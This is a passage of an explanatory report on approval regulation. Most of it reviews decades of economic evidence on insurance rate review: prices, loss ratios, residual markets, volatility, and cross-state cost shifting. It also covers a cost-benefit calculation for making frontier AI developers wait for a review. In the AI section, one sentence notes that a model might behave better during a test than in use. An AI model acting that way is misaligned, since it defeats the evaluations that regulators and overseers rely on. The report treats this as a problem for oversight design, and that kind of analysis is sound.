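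A company also has a reason not to submit a product that it expects to fail. Suppose companies develop 100 products, of which 40 have serious flaws, and abandon 30 of the flawed ones because they expect a rejection. The regulator receives 70 products, 10 of them flawed, and rejects five of the flawed ones. It has rejected only 7 percent of submissions, yet 35 of the 40 flawed products never reach the market. A low rejection rate therefore doesn't prove that a review is a formality. The regulator's records would also omit any sound products that companies abandoned because approval was too expensive.

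Companies may decide not to look for flaws at all. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that divides limited resources between making its product work and investigating whether it is harmful. The regulator can investigate only after launch. If it allows products whose harm is unknown and fines companies when the harm is known, the company has no reason to investigate, because discovering a problem before launch would only lead to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator might instead ban products whose harm is unknown and charge the maximum fine when it is known. Investigating could then save the product from a ban, but the fine would take all the profit, so the company still has no reason to investigate.

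When companies race for a market that only one can win, each spends less on investigating harm than a monopolist would, according to Figueroa and colleagues. Their combined spending can still exceed the monopolist's, because several companies are investigating.

A law can avoid part of this problem by requiring tests regardless of what they might find. Where companies design their own risk management, as in California, a developer still has some room to skip a test if it might not like the result.

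### What approval would need to work for frontier AI

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. The company must test before it goes further, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to let the company proceed. The veto also gives the regulator influence over how companies test. Drug companies earn most of their profit from new products, so they also want to stay in good standing with the agency that will judge the next one.

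This system has worked for drugs under conditions that AI only partly meets, one of which is a clearly defined product. A drug's molecule doesn't change after approval, but developers and their customers can alter an AI model by training it further or connecting it to other software. The law has to define when an altered model needs a new review, and under the EU Code the company is the first to judge whether a change is significant enough to require one.

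The regulator also has to know who is developing what. This is easier while there are few developers and training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it can notice large projects. Carpenter and Ezell warn that cheaper training could increase the number of developers, and that some might move to countries with weaker rules.

Measuring the risk is harder. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, for example, and trials are large enough to estimate how often it occurs. AI reviewers have no comparable list of warning signs. Red teamers look for failures they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare them to the officials who stress-tested financial institutions before 2008 without considering a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in use. Testing has improved since they wrote in 2024, but the problem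 remains. Anthropic was uncertain whether its September 2026 model would significantly help someone make a known weapon.

The regulator must be able to check that the tests took place and that the company reported them properly. Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and they found no comparable oversight of AI developers. They consider the two greatest obstacles to approval regulation to be enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

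Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval before AI models are deployed. The US drug law of 1906 let officials inspect products and remove them from the market, but gave them no veto over new drugs. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove that a drug works came in 1962, after pharmacology and the study of clinical trials had advanced. AI regulators could likewise collect results first and acquire a veto once they know how to use it. Carpenter and Ezell see a danger in this gradual approach too, since the most severe harms might occur before regulators have learned enough.

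### What a month of waiting is worth

A simple calculation shows when a government should make a developer wait for a review. Let p be the chance that the evaluation results reveal a serious flaw, h the harm per day of use before someone corrects it, and d the number of days of exposure that the review avoids. Let c be the cost of each day's delay to the developer and to the people who would have used the model, and t the number of days they wait. Waiting is worthwhile if

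p × h × d > c × t

The figures here are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. Suppose a law requires a 30-day wait before launch. Without the wait, the reviewer would receive the full results three weeks after launch, roughly the latest the EU Code allows, and need 30 days to read them. The developer would then need nine days to fix any serious flaw. Review before launch therefore avoids 21 + 30 + 9 = 60 days of exposure to such a flaw. The chance of a serious flaw is 5 percent, the flaw would cause $4 million of harm a day, and each day of delay costs $300,000.

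- Expected harm avoided: 0.05 × $4 million × 60 = $12 million
- Cost of waiting: $300,000 × 30 = $9 million

The wait is worth $3 million on average. But if the reviewer received the full results on launch day and the developer didn't have to wait, the exposure would last only 39 days, and avoiding it would be worth $7.8 million, less than the cost of a 30-day wait. Earlier access to the results can thus remove the case for a compulsory delay. Access well before launch can be even better. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for more than a month before partners received it. A review during that time might not have delayed the partners if the results were ready and the model didn't change too much afterwards.

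The value of d also depends on how well anyone looks for problems after release. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. If nobody collects the evidence, a flawed product can remain in use much longer than 60 days.

So far, the calculation treats all the harm as permanent. If later refunds or repairs can undo part of it, only the rest should count in favor of waiting. With the same figures, the answer changes as follows.

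| Share of harm that cannot be undone | Expected permanent harm avoided | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $9 million | Release |
| 25% | $3 million | $9 million | Release |
| 50% | $6 million | $9 million | Release |
| 75% | $9 million | $9 million | Equal |
| 100% | $12 million | $9 million | Wait |

An insurance overcharge that the insurer must refund, as under Florida's use-and-file rule, would be near the top of the table. The same overcharge would be much harder to undo in a file-and-use state that doesn't order refunds. Deaths from an AI-assisted attack would be at the bottom.

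Some harm would continue even after the correction. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), other people can keep running their copies. Suppose a quarter of the daily harm continued for another year. A review that caught the flaw before release would avoid another 0.05 × $1 million × 365, or about $18 million. Together with the original $12 million, that would justify a wait of about 100 days.

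Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, reach a similar result in a more general model. The regulator learns an activity's true effect only after it begins, and stopping it then has a cost. Blocking it in advance is right only if its expected effect is harmful and the cost of stopping it later is high enough. If that cost is low, even an activity that is expected to be harmful can be worth trying, because it may prove beneficial and the regulator can stop it if it doesn't.

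In that model, nobody learns anything while the activity is blocked. But AI evaluations produce some evidence before release, so a month's wait can be sensible even when a ban would not be. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also warn that companies may deliberately make an activity harder to reverse. Their example is Facebook, which bought WhatsApp and then began integrating the two platforms, making a breakup more expensive. An AI developer could do something similar by building a new model into many customers' products before the reviewer had read the results.

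### The reviewer in the models

Most of these models assume a very capable reviewer, and none includes a backlog. Shavell's regulator doesn't know each company's risk, but it sets the best possible standard for the average company, and every company obeys. In the model of Henry and colleagues, the regulator sees each result as soon as it arrives, interprets it correctly and wants what is best for society. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's regulator learns the activity's exact effect, at no cost, soon after it begins. The regulator in Figueroa and colleagues' model is more realistic, since it has a limited budget and its investigations can fail. It also gives consumers' interests more weight than companies' profits, which makes it too cautious. But they assume that a product earns no profit and does no harm during the investigation, so a slow investigation has no downside in their model.

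A less competent or slower reviewer could easily reverse the answer in the 30-day example. The $12 million benefit assumes that the reviewer notices every serious flaw the results reveal. A reviewer who noticed half of them would prevent only $6 million of harm, and the wait would still cost $9 million. The wait is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least three-quarters of the flaws. Even with a perfect reviewer, the cost of delay equals the benefit after 40 days. With a reviewer who catches 90 percent of the flaws, it does so after 36. A deadline would limit the delay, but if it passed before anyone had read the results, the 30-day wait would still have cost $9 million and prevented no harm.

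## Comparisons of states and provinces on price and availability

Since the early 1970s, economists have compared insurance in states with and without prior approval. Their studies show how approval works when it is run by ordinary officials rather than the ideal reviewers assumed in most of the theory. In the United States, prior approval has had little lasting effect on the average price of car insurance. Prices have been less stable under it, and ordinary insurers have turned away more drivers, especially in a few strict states. Two Canadian studies have conflicting findings on price stability, and the later one found no clear effect on availability.

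Most of these studies use regression, a statistical method that estimates how prices differ between states with different laws after accounting for other differences, such as traffic or the mix of insurers. Regression can only account for differences that someone has measured.

### Why a loss ratio is an indirect measure of price

Drivers in crowded states have more accidents, so they pay higher premiums whatever the law. Many researchers therefore compare loss ratios, meaning claims divided by premiums. In the earlier example, the insurer expected $702 in claims for each $1,080 premium. Its loss ratio would be 65 percent, and customers would pay $1.54 for each dollar of claims. If the regulator allowed only $1,003, the loss ratio would be 70 percent and customers would pay $1.43.

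The loss ratio can mislead because it depends on claims as well as prices. If a bad winter raised average claims to $810, the ratio would reach 75 percent even if no insurer had cut its prices. In a state where the average driver pays $1,300 and claims average $910, the ratio is 70 percent. Insurance therefore looks cheaper there than where the average driver pays $1,080, but drivers pay $220 more.

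Strict regulation may itself raise claims, because risky drivers have less reason to drive carefully or to drive less when a regulator keeps their prices low. *The Effects of Regulated Premium Subsidies on Insurance Costs* (Weiss, Tennyson and Regan, 2010) looked for this effect in annual data on US states from 1980 to 1998. *The Impact of Regulation on the Availability and Profitability of Auto Insurance* (Kelly, Kleffner and Li, 2013) reviews that article and related work, and reports that stricter regulation led to higher claims and higher premiums overall. In that case, a high loss ratio would be a bad sign for drivers.

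The loss ratio also depends on insurers' profits and non-claim expenses. It rises if they earn less profit or become more efficient, but also if they cut back on service. Direct writers, which sell through their own agents, have lower costs than insurers that use independent agents, so they tend to have higher loss ratios under any law. A careful study has to account for direct writers' share of each state's market.

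### Average prices

The first studies used data from the late 1960s and early 1970s, when deregulation had barely begun, and tended to find higher prices under regulation (Suponcic and Tennyson 1998, *Rate Regulation and the Industrial Organization of Automobile Insurance*). Research on later years mostly found lower prices under regulation.

Cummins and Harrington (1987), in *The Impact of Rate Regulation in U.S. Property-Liability Insurance Markets*, compared the 15 largest insurers in each of four lines of insurance across 32 states in 1977. They controlled for how each insurer sold its policies, whether its policyholders owned it, its investment income, its national size and how concentrated the state's market was. The last two columns give the remaining difference between competitive and prior-approval states.

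| Line of insurance | Average loss ratio, prior approval | Average loss ratio, competitive rating | Adjusted difference, file and use | Adjusted difference, use and file or no file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private cars | 75.3% | 69.1% | 6.1 points lower | 8.8 points lower |
| Commercial vehicles | 65.8% | 62.2% | 6.3 points lower | 8.4 points lower |
| Homeowners | 64.7% | 57.4% | 6.3 points lower | 5.1 points lower |
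| General liability | 50.9% | 53.2% | Not significant | Not significant |

For private cars, the simple averages imply that a dollar of claims cost $1.33 under prior approval and $1.45 under competitive rating. Some states had no-fault laws, under which drivers claim from their own insurer regardless of who caused the accident. Allowing for these laws narrowed the adjusted differences for private cars to 6.0 and 7.0 points.

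Slow approvals don't easily explain this result. The industry's loss ratio was lower in 1977 than in any other year from 1973 to 1985. In such a profitable year, competing insurers should cut prices sooner than insurers waiting for a regulator, so loss ratios should have been higher in the competitive states. Cummins and Harrington found lower loss ratios there for car and home insurance, and suggest that regulators in the other states held prices down under pressure from consumers. Their estimates are probably less precise than they look, because the method treats the roughly 470 observations for each line of insurance as independent, even though insurers in the same state share the same law and bad weather.

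*Auto Insurance* (1986), by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, covers 1975 to 1983 and measures price as both the average premium adjusted for inflation and the premium per dollar of claims. The results for liability insurance, which pays for harm a driver does to others, depended on how urban a state was.

| Type of state | Average premium under competitive rating, compared with prior approval | Premium per dollar of claims, same comparison |
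|---|---|---|
| Less urban | 4% lower | 4% higher |
| Average | 5% higher | 9% higher |
| More urban | 13% higher | 14% higher |

In the less urban states, drivers paid less under competitive rating but more per dollar of claims, as measured by the loss ratio. For coverage of damage to a driver's own car, the auditors found no difference in price per dollar of claims. Premiums for this coverage were about 8 percent higher under competitive rating in states that made insurance compulsory, and no different in the others.

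In *The Role of Collective Pricing in Auto Insurance*, Eisenach (1985) of the Federal Trade Commission compared prior-approval states with open-competition states in the early 1980s, though his main question was whether insurers that set prices together charged more. After allowing for risk, economic conditions and population, he found that the law made no significant difference to liability premiums or claims per insured car.

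In *Price and Availability Tradeoffs of Automobile Insurance Regulation* (1989), Grabowski, Viscusi and Evans found that prices were lower relative to claims in states that regulated rates. Suponcic and Tennyson put the average reduction in this and similar studies at 3 to 7 cents per dollar of claims, with significantly larger reductions in a few states.

Researchers have cited a 2001 article by Cummins, Phillips and Tennyson, *Regulation, Political Influence, and the Price of Automobile Insurance*, for two different conclusions. Tennyson lists it among studies showing that regulation, on average, reduced insurers' profits and their markup over claims. *The Effects of Rate Regulation on the Volatility of Auto Insurance Prices* (Leadbetter, Voll and Wieder, 2008) cites it as evidence that strict regulation doesn't lower prices in the long run. Both could be true, because growth in claims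 can offset the effect of a smaller markup on premiums.

Harrington's 2002 study, *Effects of Prior-Approval Rate Regulation of Auto Insurance*, followed the states for about 25 years, much longer than most of the other studies. He allowed for differences in coverage, expenses and the number of direct writers. Loss ratios were slightly higher under prior approval, but writing in *Regulation*, he describes the effect as negligible and due mainly to the 1970s. According to Kelly and colleagues, a 2002 study by Barth that used individual insurers' loss ratios also found no evidence that regulation reduced insurers' profits.

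The US studies are therefore evidence of a modest reduction in price relative to claims in the late 1970s and early 1980s. They don't show that the reduction lasted, or that prior approval reliably reduces what drivers pay.

### Health insurance and the Consumer Federation's comparison

The best evidence that prior approval restrains prices comes from health insurance. *States with stronger health insurance rate review authority experienced lower premiums* (Karaca-Mandic et al., 2015) covers the individual market from 2010 to 2013, just after the Affordable Care Act became law, and adjusts premiums for differences in insurers, insurance and medical markets, politics and population.

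Some states combined prior approval with a loss ratio requirement, a rule about the share of premiums that insurers spend on medical claims. The average adjusted premium in these states was $3,489 over the period, compared with $3,617 in states that had no power to block an increase. The trends differed more, with premiums falling about 2 percent in the first group, from $3,526 to $3,452, and rising nearly 8 percent in the second, from $3,422 to $3,683. *State Approval Requirement Leads to Slower Increases in Health Insurance Rates* (University of Minnesota School of Public Health, 2015) reports that prior approval was associated overall with a rate of increase 10 percentage points lower.

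The dollar figures can't separate the effect of prior approval from that of the loss ratio requirement. The comparison group includes file-and-use states, but their regulators had no authority to block an increase, unlike most of their counterparts in car insurance. The study therefore tests whether regulators should have a veto more than whether they should use it before or after a price takes effect. The period was also unusual because 44 states improved their review programs, for instance by hiring actuaries. The researchers wanted to see whether the results would hold over a longer period and in the expanded market.

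The best-known case for prior approval in car insurance is the Consumer Federation of America's *Nationwide Study of Auto Insurance Regulation Finds that Consumers Fare Better* (2008). From 1989 to 2005, rates rose 54 percent in the 15 states that the Federation classified as having prior approval, less than in any other group except the one state that set rates itself. California had the smallest increase of any state, 12.9 percent. Insurers' profits were slightly lower in the prior-approval group and competition was similar to that in other states, so the Federation concluded that regulation had held down prices without driving out competitors.

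Insurers' trade associations objected that the Federation had compared how fast prices grew and ignored how high they already were. Suppose one state's average premium rises 54 percent, from $1,000 to $1,540, while another's rises 80 percent, from $700 to $1,260. Prices grow more slowly in the first state, but its drivers end up paying $280 more. Leadbetter and colleagues note that seven of the ten states with the highest average premiums in 1997–2000, including the top five, actively regulated car insurance rates.

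The American Insurance Association argued that most of California's savings came from a fall in claims that had little to do with regulation, according to Insurance Journal's *Consumer Federation Says Prior Approval Works, Industry Says Not True*. This is a serious problem for the Federation's comparison of averages for groups of states. Premiums can grow slowly because a regulator resists increases or because drivers have fewer accidents, and the averages don't distinguish between the two. The industry's point about expensive states has a similar flaw, since high premiums in a regulated state may reflect traffic and medical costs that predate the regulation.

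### What the legal label hides

One commissioner may approve nearly every filing while another with the same powers cuts most of them. Eisenach tried to account for this by adding predictions of how each state's commissioner would behave, based on a confidential study. He had found no significant effect from the law alone, but with the predictions added, he found that prior approval might raise premiums and claims in some states and lower them in others. He warned that his measures were crude.

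An average can also hide a large effect in a few places. Suppose 25 states require prior approval. In 20 of them officials approve whatever insurers file, and in the other five they hold prices down by 10 percent. A regression that uses only the legal label would find an average reduction of 2 percent, which is wrong for every state. Harrington himself considers prior approval relatively benign in some states and mostly blames others that delay changes and keep prices artificially low for risky customers.

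Suponcic and Tennyson considered five states especially strict: Massachusetts, New Hampshire, New Jersey, North Carolina and South Carolina. In 1989, customers paid $1.39 per dollar of claims in the average unregulated state and $1.34 in the average regulated one, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the five strict states, they paid $1.23.

Researchers also classify the states differently. Leadbetter and colleagues count 24 with strict price regulation in 2004, while the Federation's comparison has only 15 with prior approval. Cummins and Harrington found after finishing their calculations that the official NAIC list had misclassified Ohio's law for three of their four lines of insurance. They also suggest that general liability showed no effect because regulators may have approved those filings as a formality. An AI law that requires approval could be strict or lenient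 in practice, depending on what reviewers do with the evaluation results.

### Availability

An insurer that can't charge enough to cover a driver's expected claims has a reason to turn that driver away. The driver can then go to the residual market, the insurer of last resort. Other insurers or their customers usually cover its losses. Researchers use the share of drivers in the residual market to measure how hard it is to get ordinary insurance.

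The share of drivers covered by insurers of last resort is larger under prior approval in almost every US study. The libertarian magazine Reason (1990), citing a 1986 report by congressional auditors, said the share was twice as high in prior-approval states as in competitive ones. New Jersey's insurer of last resort covered 47 percent of the state's drivers in 1989.

Those extremes don't account for the whole pattern. From 1980 to 1990, the average share was 1.2 percent in unregulated states and 2.3 percent in regulated states outside the five that Suponcic and Tennyson considered strict. Using data from 1974 to 1997, Harrington also found larger residual markets under prior approval after excluding the states with the largest ones, though Kelly and colleagues note that he did not control for other influences in this comparison. They also describe a 1997 study by Bouzouita and Bajtelsmit,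 covering 1984 to 1992, that still found larger residual markets under prior approval after controlling for population growth, competition, profits and compulsory insurance laws.

Evidence on the strictest states is partly circular. Suponcic and Tennyson counted a state as strict if its residual market held at least 20 percent of drivers throughout the 1980s, and several later researchers also used residual market size to measure strictness. A study that defines strictness this way can't show that strictness makes residual markets large, though it can test whether these states differ in other respects.

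Suponcic and Tennyson compared the number of car insurers in all 50 states from 1987 to 1992, holding constant the number of cars, income, population density, migration, region and the number of pricing territories. Regulated states had about four fewer insurers than unregulated ones, or 3.5 percent fewer. The five strict states had about 30 fewer, or 27 percent. They also had 24 percent fewer national insurers that specialize in cars, which tend to have low costs. If those insurers stay away, regulation that holds down profits could eventually make insurance more expensive.

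Drivers in the residual market still have insurance, and the congressional auditors found that the overall share of insured drivers was no different under prior approval. Coverage in state plans was often limited, but it generally cost less in prior-approval states than in competitive ones. Other rules also affected which drivers ended up in the residual market. Massachusetts and North Carolina barred insurers from pricing by age or sex, and insurers there stopped voluntarily covering certain drivers. Michigan banned pricing by sex and marital status, but the size of its state plan changed only slightly.

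Kelly and colleagues tried to separate these rules from prior approval in Canada. They studied the six provinces with private car insurance from 1991 to 2008 (108 annual observations) and controlled for population density, average premiums, profits, competition, stock returns and the insurance industry's cycle of high and low prices. On average, 4.25 percent of cars were in the residual market or a similar pool. They estimated that prior approval raised that share by 0.08 percentage points, but the estimate was not statistically significant, with a margin of error from a reduction of about 0.6 points to an increase of about 0.7.

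More forceful measures had larger effects. Alberta's maximum price for each driving record added 7.6 percentage points. Orders to cut or freeze rates added about 0.9, though the evidence for that effect was weak. Laws that required insurers to accept any customer who met their own guidelines also added about 0.9 in the same model. Two market conditions, stock returns and the insurance cycle, accounted for 22.5 percent of the variation when the researchers considered them alone.

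These results suggest that holding prices down, rather than reviewing them in advance, pushed Canadian drivers out of the ordinary market. But the test of prior approval was weak, because Ontario had it throughout the period, the other provinces adopted it only between 2003 and 2005, and Alberta introduced its maximum prices at about the same time. The US evidence links prior approval to larger residual markets more consistently, but that link too may reflect how some states used their powers.

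### Volatility

Prior approval could smooth prices if regulators spread increases over time. It could also make prices jump, because an insurer's costs keep changing while it waits for a decision. The Insurance Research Council's *Rate Regulation in Personal Auto Insurance* reports that approvals became more cumbersome from 2010 to 2023. Filings are also expensive to prepare, so an insurer may put off several small increases and then request a large one.

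In US data, the second effect seems to be larger. Harrington found that both loss ratios and the growth of spending on car insurance varied more under prior approval. Kelly and colleagues cite an earlier study by Tennyson, covering 1972 to 1986, which found that regulation also made loss ratios more variable but didn't cause the insurance cycle or greatly change its length.

Leadbetter and colleagues studied premiums directly, because they considered the loss ratio a measure of the insurer's price and not of what consumers pay. Using data on six Canadian provinces from 1984 to 2001, they predicted each province's average premium from average claims, accident frequency, insurers' profit margins, general inflation and competition. They then squared the prediction errors to measure unexplained volatility, which was more than three times as high under prior approval, assuming no change in claims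 or competition.

Ontario was the only province with prior approval in those years, so other changes there could have affected the result. It introduced no-fault insurance at about the same time, and the cost of accident benefits, which pay injured people whoever was at fault, rose 476 percent from 1989 to 2001. When the researchers tested each type of coverage separately, prior approval increased volatility for accident benefits but had no significant effect for liability, collision or comprehensive coverage. Two of the three authors worked for the Insurance Bureau of Canada, an industry association, and the third for an insurance compensation body.

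Kelly and colleagues could use data from the years when other provinces adopted prior approval. They found that neither prior approval nor any other regulatory measure they tested had a significant effect on the volatility of loss ratios. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since one measured premiums and the other loss ratios, but the Canadian evidence for greater volatility depends heavily on one type of coverage in one province. The US evidence is stronger, particularly for loss ratios.

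### Why states with high costs may choose strict rules

Voters and politicians tend to demand price controls when insurance is expensive. An earlier version of the article by Cummins, Phillips and Tennyson, which Suponcic and Tennyson cite, found that states were more likely to regulate car insurance if they had more accidents, costlier claims or more young drivers. The price per dollar of claims had no separate effect on that choice. The insurance industry's political influence also seemed to affect whether states regulated and how strictly.

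This can bias a comparison in either direction. Researchers may blame regulation for the high premiums that led to it, or credit it if unusually high costs later return to normal. Comparisons of volatility have the same problem. Ontario began requiring approval after a period of rising rates, insurer failures and talk of nationalizing the industry. Leadbetter and colleagues suggest that volatile prices may lead to regulation, which then makes prices even more volatile, but they didn't test this.

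Weiss and colleagues tried to correct for the choice of law by using methods that treat regulation as partly a result of conditions in each state. Suponcic and Tennyson tried a similar correction for insurers' market shares, but the results were too sensitive to small changes in the model. They then looked at growth within each state from 1988 to 1992 and found that sales by the four largest car insurers grew more slowly in the five strict states than elsewhere, while ordinary regulation had no significant effect.

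Comparing growth removes fixed differences between states, such as geography, but these states were already strict when the data began. Better evidence comes from states that changed their rules, such as South Carolina and Massachusetts, and from research such as Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva's, which compares how insurers set prices in strict and lenient states.

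## Evidence from rule changes and state borders

A home insurer that operates in 15 states answers to 15 regulators, so researchers can compare one company's behavior under strict and lenient review in the same year. This avoids a weakness in many older comparisons, where strict and lenient states also had different mixes of insurers. The results suggest that after heavy losses, insurers hold prices down in strict states and raise them in lenient ones. States that have changed their laws provide less certain evidence, because most changed several rules at once.

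### Measuring strictness from filings

Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva (2022), in *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*, used home insurance filings from 49 states and Washington, DC, between 2009 and 2019. They divided the rate change an insurer received after review by its target, the change its actuaries calculated it needed. An insurer that has a target of 10 percent and receives 5 percent has a ratio of 0.5, the median in their data. They subtracted each state's average ratio from 1 to get a strictness score, then used the scores to sort the states into three groups. The strict group includes California and North Carolina, and the lenient group includes Virginia, South Carolina and New Hampshire.

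The score reflects what happened to filings, so it can distinguish two commissioners who use the same legal powers differently. But it also reflects insurers' own choices. The Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force's *U.S. Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation* (2026), a draft paper by state regulators working through NAIC, points out that insurers regularly request less than their calculations support, especially in competitive markets. If an insurer's calculations support a 10 percent increase and it requests and gets 5 percent, its ratio is 0.5 although the regulator cut nothing. The insurer may have requested less because it expected a refusal or worried about a cheaper rival.

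Insurers could also inflate their targets where they expect regulators to cut them. If that explained the scores, insurers in strict states should be at least as profitable as those elsewhere, but Oh and colleagues found lower profits there. Targets also responded to losses about equally in all three groups of states. Competition reduces profits too, so lower profits are weaker evidence against the task force's point, but market concentration was similar across the groups.

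The published version, *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*, appeared in the Journal of Finance in June 2026 and adds an instrument, a variable that predicts the supposed cause, here strictness, and affects the outcome only through that cause. Oh and colleagues used each state's regulatory rules to predict how strict it would be, then related prices to that prediction. An insurer can inflate the target in its filing, but that can't change the state's rules. The method would still mislead if something else, such as a history of expensive disasters, had influenced both the rules and later prices.

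### What insurers do after a bad year

Without regulation, an insurer would normally raise prices after heavy claims, because the claims leave it with less money and may change its view of the risk. Slides of the same title by Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva (2023) report regressions on 19,308 observations, each for one insurer in one state in one year. The regressions control for lasting differences between insurers in each state and for anything that affected all of a state's insurers in the same year.

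When an insurer's claims in a lenient state rise by 50 cents for each dollar of premiums, its rate change the next year is about 0.4 percentage points higher, and it is about 4 percentage points more likely to file for a change. In a strict state, neither effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. The responses in lenient states are modest, given that the average insurer's rates rose by 3.6 percent a year.

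An insurer's losses in other states had a larger effect in lenient states. The table shows the estimated effects of a large increase in claims across all the insurer's other states, from 30 to 86 cents per dollar of premiums.

| Where the insurer files | Added rate change the next year | Added chance of filing | Average yearly rate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict states | 0.05 points, not significant | None | 3.4% |
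| Middle group | 0.4 points, weak evidence | 0.7 points, not significant | 4.5% |
| Lenient states | 1.0 points | 8.5 points | 3.3% |

In lenient states, the additional price increase is nearly 30 percent of the usual yearly increase. Prices in these states rise after losses in strict or middle-group states, but not after losses in other lenient states. A wildfire in California would therefore raise prices in Virginia but not in North Carolina, while a storm in Virginia would raise prices only in Virginia.

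Oh and colleagues call this a cross-subsidy, in which customers in lenient states pay part of the cost of insuring people in strict ones. If prices in lenient states kept growing at their past rate, homeowners there would pay an extra $8 billion over ten years, and the researchers attribute about $2.4 billion of that to the cross-subsidy.

Oh and colleagues suggest that insurers normally keep prices below the level that would earn the most this year, because they want to keep customers for later years. A large loss, such as one from a California fire, makes immediate income more valuable, so the insurer raises prices in states where regulators will let it, such as Virginia. Competition limits how far it can raise them. Among the lenient states, the effect was 43 percent of the usual yearly increase in the less competitive ones and 17 percent in the more competitive ones.

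Kalda, Sharma, Soni and colleagues (2024) also found that costs moved between places. When insurers were short of capital, they raised premiums both where disasters had struck and where they hadn't. At other times, they mainly rejected more applicants in the unaffected areas. A shortage of capital can therefore spread costs by itself, while Oh and colleagues show that regulation influences where those costs go. But the evidence on capital in their 2022 draft is mixed. Financially weaker insurers responded more strongly in one of the draft's two analyses, but the difference was less clear in the other, and stronger insurers also raised prices.

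### Either side of a state border

California and Virginia differ in much more than regulation. To compare places with nearly the same weather, Oh and colleagues studied 514 ZIP codes along 11 borders between a strict state and a lenient one, such as the border between North and South Carolina. They used insurers' quotes from 2011 to 2020 for one standard policy, with $350,000 of coverage and a $1,000 deductible on a 30-year-old house. Quotes were 14 percent lower on the strict side and grew 7 percentage points less over the period.

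When both sides had an unusually bad year, insurers raised their quotes 4 to 6 percent more on the lenient side. The researchers also looked at disasters in strict states elsewhere. Compared with insurers that had less business in the affected state, those that collected more than 2 percent of their premiums there raised their quotes on the lenient side of the border by an additional 3 to 6 percent relative to the strict side.

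This result is evidence against the alternative explanation that insurers raise quotes because they learn about risk from distant disasters. The task force notes that a Florida hurricane can reveal weaknesses in certain buildings, and that modelers then revise their forecasts for the whole Atlantic coast. Such knowledge should raise quotes on both sides of a border, and at insurers that lost nothing in the disaster. Better coverage can't explain the increases either, because the policy is the same throughout.

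Eleven borders are still a small sample. The margins of error are also calculated as if ZIP codes with the same regulator were separate evidence, so the estimates may be less precise than they look. In *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*, a set of slides discussing the paper, Weill (2023) observed that the paper doesn't rest on one bullet-proof natural experiment. Its case is persuasive mainly because the filings and the quotes have different weaknesses but lead to the same conclusion.

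### The regulators' reply

State regulators reject that conclusion. The task force argues that an insurer must justify each state's rates with that state's expected costs, that a reviewer would notice padding, and that an insurer that overcharged would lose customers to competitors.

The task force cites a study in which NAIC's research center examined 35 filings. The center read Iowa filings from before and after a 2017 hailstorm in Minnesota, and Virginia filings from before and after hurricanes Harvey and Irma and the 2018 California wildfires. None of the filings included losses from another state. The researchers also looked for indirect signs of such losses, such as more cautious forecasts or higher profit allowances, and found no pattern. In Iowa, one insurer raised its profit allowance from 6 to 7 percent, while two others cut theirs from about 7 percent to about 5.

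This is good evidence that insurers don't openly charge one state for another's disasters, but weak evidence against the smaller effect that Oh and colleagues estimated. An added increase of 1 percentage point would be hard to detect in 35 filings that also reflect local claims. The effect also may not appear in the calculations, because insurers often request less than they calculate. An insurer that lost money in California could request more of the calculated increase in Virginia. The researchers compared calculated and requested rates, but the task force's draft gives no figures for that comparison.

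NAIC's *Cross-Subsidization in Homeowners Insurance*, a slide presentation, calls cost shifting between states the "most debated" of three kinds of cross-subsidy. It describes the evidence as stronger for federal flood insurance and for residual markets, whose losses can lead to visible charges on other policyholders.

### How far prices moved over a decade

Small yearly differences add up. Oh and colleagues estimated how prices would have changed between 2008 and 2019 under two alternatives. In one, the strict states approved the same share of insurers' targets as other states did. In the other, prices outside the strict states responded to out-of-state losses only as much as prices in the strict states did. The table shows their results applied to a premium of $1,000 in 2008.

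| States | Actual premium in 2019 | Estimated premium under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | $1,430 | $1,560 |
| All others | $1,470 | $1,370 |

By this estimate, strict review saved customers in the states that used it $130 a year by 2019 and cost customers in other states $100. The $1,560 figure is probably too high because it is based on the assumption that insurers' targets would have stayed the same, when an insurer that received a larger increase in 2012 would have needed a smaller one in 2013.

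The savings also went disproportionately to people in dangerous places. In the lenient and middle groups, riskier ZIP codes had higher prices. In strict states the connection between risk and price was weak, and prices in the riskiest areas were well below expected losses. Homeowners there had less reason to strengthen their houses or to build somewhere safer.

### Leaving strict states

An insurer that can't charge enough can also leave a state, but few did in the years the 2022 draft covers. In a typical year, a large insurer had a 0.17 percent chance of leaving a given state, and a small one had a 0.44 percent chance. Strict states lost more small insurers than other states did, but not more large ones. Insurers canceled or declined to renew 3.3 percent of policies a year, and the rate was only 0.2 percentage points higher in strict states. Residual markets sold less than 3 percent of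 all home coverage in 2018. Their share exceeded 10 percent only in North Carolina, Massachusetts and Florida.

Oh and colleagues suggest several reasons why insurers stay. Many customers buy home and car insurance from the same company, so an insurer that stops selling one may lose the other. Insurers also feared that regulators would retaliate by regulating their other products more strictly. An insurer that left and later returned would have to obtain new licenses and rebuild its sales network.

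The published version is less reassuring because it lists more insurers leaving highly regulated states among the long-run effects. Holding prices down may therefore appear to do little harm for years, while insurers absorb some losses and recover others elsewhere, before it begins to affect who can buy insurance.

Lenient states have avoided some of this at policyholders' expense. The NAIC presentation describes states exposed to hail and tornadoes, many of which let prices rise with losses. Insurers have mostly stayed but have narrowed their coverage, for example by raising deductibles and paying only the depreciated value of a damaged roof.

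### California after Proposition 103

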